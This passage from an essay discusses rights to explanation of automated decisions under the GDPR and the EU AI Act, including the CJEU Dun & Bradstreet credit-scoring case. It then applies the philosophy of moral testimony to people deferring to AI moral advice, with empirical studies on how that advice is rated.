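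A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The reason was an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found that she could not be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK anything more. It had already given her a score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, held that the agency had done enough.

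CK then asked Vienna's administrative court to enforce the decision, and the court appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want such a check because, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet she had actually been assessed as unable to afford €10 a month.

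The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. Even if the process is complicated, the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not a concise and intelligible explanation, and CK could know the whole formula without understanding why the company had refused her.

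The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation as clear enough if it told CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. On its own, this might allow the kind of answer that mentions the borrower's income but leaves out her missed payments. However, the agency must also say which data it used, and the GDPR separately entitles people to see their data and check that it is correct. A borrower who used all these rights would have a good chance of finding the other person's missed payment.

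The word "actually" in the ruling also matters, because the agency's statement about equal weighting could not help CK understand the refusal if the agency had assessed her by some other method. The judges said the agency would have to explain any difference between the actual result and the one CK had received.

The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied people access in such cases. The Court of Justice does not settle the dispute itself, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the Vienna court had to apply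 the ruling to CK.

The judges' reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's. The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, but the judges said this right would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for the decision. They required an explanation that CK could understand, but did not require anyone at the agency to understand why people like her fail to pay their phone bills.

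This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. An applicant may still have no such right if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's article on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The changes were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

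### Who has to understand what under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the people who oversee AI systems and the people affected by them. Article 14 concerns overseers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and lending. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. The harbour master needed this kind of understanding of her forecasting model. An overseer could have it and still be unable to tell April why the system ranked her low.

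April's own right would come from Article 86, if she and Herbert were in the EU. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output and that significantly affect a person. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person such as Herbert makes the final decision.

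BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, asks for official guidance on how much an explanation must contain. BEUC wants people to be able to tell from the explanation whether the organisation has broken the law, for example by failing to provide real human oversight. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so BEUC notes that it does not apply where the GDPR right does. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

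The two articles now have different starting dates. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of certain regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which keeps the general date of 2 August 2026 in *Article 113*, Holistic AI's copy of the amended timetable.

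It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A lender might argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly (though public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030). A private lender with an old model might claim that it will never owe an explanation under Article 86, although it could still owe one under the GDPR. If courts reject these arguments, organisations like Herbert's already have to explain their decisions to people like April, sixteen months before anyone has to ensure that Herbert can understand the system's limits.

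## Are moral conclusions different?

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for how long they have lived at one address, and wonders whether this is fair to people who move for work. She asks an AI, which says the practice is unfair, and she drops it without understanding why it is unfair. She has relied on the AI much as the harbour master relied on the storm forecast, but many philosophers would think that something had gone wrong only in her case.

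Philosophers have mostly debated whether moral conclusions are different by considering cases of asking other people. Moral testimony is what someone tells us about a moral question, and it is *pure* when the speaker gives a verdict without reasons. Hills (2013) says in *Moral Testimony* that nobody objects to asking a friend whether animals can suffer, or to taking a friend's moral advice and weighing it for oneself. But believing that eating meat is wrong just because the friend says so seems odd. The oddity is hard to explain, since a reliable friend could apparently give one knowledge.

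### What deference leaves out

Hills's explanation starts with an example that Grimm also discusses. A person is told that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer, but cannot say what follows for fish or for well-kept animals. Hills concludes that this person may have moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding.

One reason to want moral understanding is that it helps people judge new cases correctly. An AI could also answer the question about fish, but somebody would have to ask it. A person who does not understand what was wrong with the farm may keep buying eggs from caged hens because it never occurs to her that eggs raise the same problem.

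Hills also thinks that acting well requires understanding. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has *moral worth*, which Hills defines as doing the right thing for the right reasons. She adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is not responding to what makes it right, so his action has no moral worth either. By the same argument, the lender is now fair to people who move for work, but not for the reasons that make its treatment of them fair.

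Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to defer to someone who can tell them what to do. She compares this to drinking: a temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he cannot stop should not try to copy her. Hills also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtle cases of it. Jones thinks he should accept what the women he knows tell him, even when he cannot see what they see.

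### Sliwa's defence of deference

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference in general. In one example, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. They would benefit if it were, so they don't trust their own judgement and ask a friend. If they went over the question by themselves afterwards, they might only talk themselves out of the friend's answer. Sliwa also thinks some people are better at particular moral distinctions, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

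Sliwa argues that the examples that make moral deference look bad involve other faults. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child, since it would ruin his expensive suit. It is disturbing that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, he is right to ask. Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. The trouble is that thoughtful people disagree about meat, and she could just as easily have asked a friend who would have told her the opposite. Likewise, when experts disagree about whether a supposed Monet is genuine, asking one of them doesn't settle it. Sliwa also describes a woman who asks her mother to make her hard decisions so that she can blame her mother when they turn out badly. A manager could easily use an AI in the same way.

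Sliwa answers the argument about moral worth by saying that a person who consults a better judge because she wants to do the right thing is already acting well. If Sam had relied on his own judgement while knowing that his friend's was better, he would have risked the child's life and deserved blame, even if he had happened to decide correctly. This seems right. The regrettable thing about Sam is his blindness to what matters, which he had before he called his friend.

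Her defence helps the lender less than it helps the engaged couple, though. It applies only when someone has reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question at hand, and it excludes controversial questions, which are often the ones people most want help with. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, agrees that testimony can give moral knowledge but argues that a false moral belief cannot make a wrong action blameless. If so, the lender has no excuse when an AI misleads her about what is fair, although the harbour master has one when a well-tested forecast misleads her. This is a harsh view, and it would give the lender a strong reason to want more than the AI's word.

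### Is the missing thing a feeling?

Laura Callahan gives another account of what deference leaves out. According to *Understanding*, she holds that genuine moral understanding involves emotional responses, which testimony cannot easily pass on. Suppose a man describes a family quarrel to an AI, which tells him that his remark to his sister was cruel and that he should apologise. He believes this and apologises, but feels no remorse. His sister could fairly complain that he still doesn't understand what he did, even if he could correctly explain why the remark was cruel and which other remarks would have been cruel too.

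Hills discusses a related point about character from Robert Howell. He thinks a virtuous person's judgements, feelings and motives fit together, and that a judgement taken from someone else may come without the matching feelings and motives. Hills answers that this can also happen to people who judge for themselves, as when someone sees that helping the needy is right but doesn't care very much. She adds that trusting a reliable person could be a first step, and the feelings could follow later.

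Fileva (2022) argues in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail, although she thinks moderate suspicion of moral testimony is correct. Perhaps no single account fits every case. Feeling matters a great deal in an apology, because remorse is part of what the sister wants. If the AI had instead told the man that he owed her £50, he could have paid in full without feeling anything.

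### Nobody can check the verdict

Hills, Callahan and Sliwa mostly discuss advisers who are reliable. But the lender has to find out whether the AI is reliable about fairness, and this may be harder than understanding its answer. Mathematicians could run the Riemann proof through a checker, and forecasters could see where Hurricane Isaias came ashore, but no program or later event can settle whether a lending rule is unfair. The lender may learn that more of her borrowers repay under the new rule, but the old rule could have been unfair even if it had picked better borrowers.

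She can check some of what the verdict depends on. Whether people who move for work lose points under the rule is a question of fact, and so is whether fish feel pain. Even with the facts, she still has to decide whether losing points for this reason is unfair, and she can compare the AI's answer only with moral judgement, her own or someone else's.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Sliwa quotes, thinks this is why moral experts are so hard to identify. Ranking people by how often they answer controversial moral questions correctly requires answering those questions first. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals for "artificial moral experts" assume both that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it.

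Sliwa replies that if the lack of an independent check counts against a friend's moral judgement, it counts equally against our own. She also points out that we rely on other people's eyesight and mathematics, although we can assess them only with our own senses and mathematical reasoning. To trust someone on a moral question, we need only some reason to think she is reliable about it, such as having seen her judge well before or having heard someone we trust recommend her.

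The comparison with mathematics has weakened since Sliwa wrote. Lean can now confirm a proof for someone who cannot follow it, but nobody can confirm a moral verdict without making a moral judgement at some point. Sliwa's point about our own judgement is correct, but it shows only that the lender's opinion is as unchecked as the AI's. To defer, the lender needs a reason to think that the AI's judgement is better than her own. When she defers to a friend, she can draw on long experience of how people who judge easy cases sensibly go on to judge harder ones. She has much less experience of AI models, and they may fail in ways that people do not.

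*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people deciding whether to defer to an AI in expert fields should go by their total evidence. On such a view, a person weighs the AI's answer along with everything else she knows, rather than letting it replace her own reasons. This is sensible advice about medical images, because tests show roughly how much weight the answer deserves. The lender could follow it too, but she would have to guess how much weight to give the AI's answer.

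### What could stand in for a check?

She might first test whether the AI's verdicts are consistent. Suppose she describes the same case in 100 ways that differ only in irrelevant details, and the AI finds the rule unfair in 70 of them and fair in 30. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the verdicts are wrong. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant details shift language models' moral judgements, and that negative details make the models judge other people's behaviour more harshly. The paper compares this with evidence that minor features of a situation also sway people. A good defence of a verdict doesn't show that the verdict is stable. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that models that answered critical questions about their moral reasoning well had failed separate tests of whether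 their verdicts were coherent.

Passing such a test would not show that the AI was right. Someone who thought animal suffering never mattered could answer the questions about meat, fish and well-kept animals consistently. Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that truth may not form a tidy system, which limits what AI moral advisers can do. If he is right, making all its verdicts fit a few neat principles might make an adviser worse.

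The lender could also check whether careful judges agree with the AI. If five people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. A majority is therefore more reliable than its members only if they are right more than half the time, and their agreement doesn't show whether they are. Many educated people once agreed, for example, that slavery was permissible. The judges may also not be independent, especially if several are AI models trained on much the same text.

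It also matters who agrees. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would advise. Agreement is more impressive when it is between people with opposite interests. If both sets of parents think it fair that the richer pair should pay more for the wedding, self-interest cannot explain the richer pair's view.

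The closest equivalent to a forecasting model's track record would be a record of whether people later endorsed the AI's moral verdicts. People who had followed its advice could say a year later whether they still thought it right, which would expose advice they regretted once they saw its effects. However, moral advice may change the standards by which people later judge it, whereas a forecast does not change where the storm goes. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning roughly that it gave more weight to the total benefit. The paper suggests that a model could pick up a moral leaning from its users and strengthen it through its advice to them. Endorsement would then rise even if the advice had not improved. The record would be better evidence if reviewers judged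 each case without seeing the AI's verdict and included some people who had lost out because of it.

With all three tests, the lender could rule out many bad advisers. She might also be justified in believing an AI's verdicts on questions where careful people mostly agree, such as whether a particular joke was unkind. On contested questions, she would mainly learn which side the AI was on.

### Do people think AI gives good moral advice?

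Several researchers have instead asked people what they think of an AI's moral advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 people recruited online rated the AI's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and hard.

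Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, show more directly why such ratings do not measure correctness. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They note that GPT-4o may have seen some of Dillion's dilemmas in training. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style, then divided 642 people into three groups and asked them to choose between the AI and the human expert.

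| What people saw | Share of choices favouring the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The last two groups read the same advice, so it was equally correct for both, yet preferences changed when the labels were removed. The rise from 27.4% is harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. In an earlier part of the study, academics and clergy with experience in ethics chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but they were so few that this could easily be due to chance. Even a clear preference among experts would have been evidence of agreement, with the limits of such evidence.

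Style can also affect the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the AI's advantage to its language. Meincke and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the substance of the advice from how well it was written. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably get higher ratings, but those ratings would be no better as a test of whether the advice was right.

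People may nevertheless act on such advice. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that AI advice on everyday dilemmas changed participants' minds as much as human advice did, although participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy. The researchers point out that being convinced by an AI's reasons can help people grow morally, whereas simply deferring to it can hold back or reverse their understanding.

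### Using the reasons and not just the verdict

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that people who let AI make their moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. It also criticises a milder proposal, that the AI apply principles users supply, because the AI might only echo what they already think. It proposes that a moral assistant should instead show people correct and convincing moral reasoning. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when speaker and hearer cooperate and the hearer does not merely defer.

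This matters more in ethics than in mathematics, because in ethics assessing the reasons for a conclusion is also the best available way to check it. A mathematician can confirm that a theorem is true without understanding why. To find out whether her rule is unfair, the lender has to ask what would make it unfair, and the answer gives her much of what she needs to understand the verdict.

Suppose the AI tells her that the rule penalises people for something that does not make them worse borrowers. She can check this against her records. She can also see that the reason does not apply to someone who moves often to escape his creditors. If the records show that frequent movers do repay less often, the AI's reason fails, but the rule might still be unfair to those who move for work and always repay. By then she is no longer deferring to the AI, even if she ends up agreeing with it.

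Sometimes people have to act before they can work this out. If an AI tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, she can stop eating it while she thinks, and lose little if the AI was mistaken. Doctors with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it have no such cautious option. If they chose on an AI's verdict alone, they could tell the family of the patient they turned away what the AI had recommended, but not why the choice was fair.
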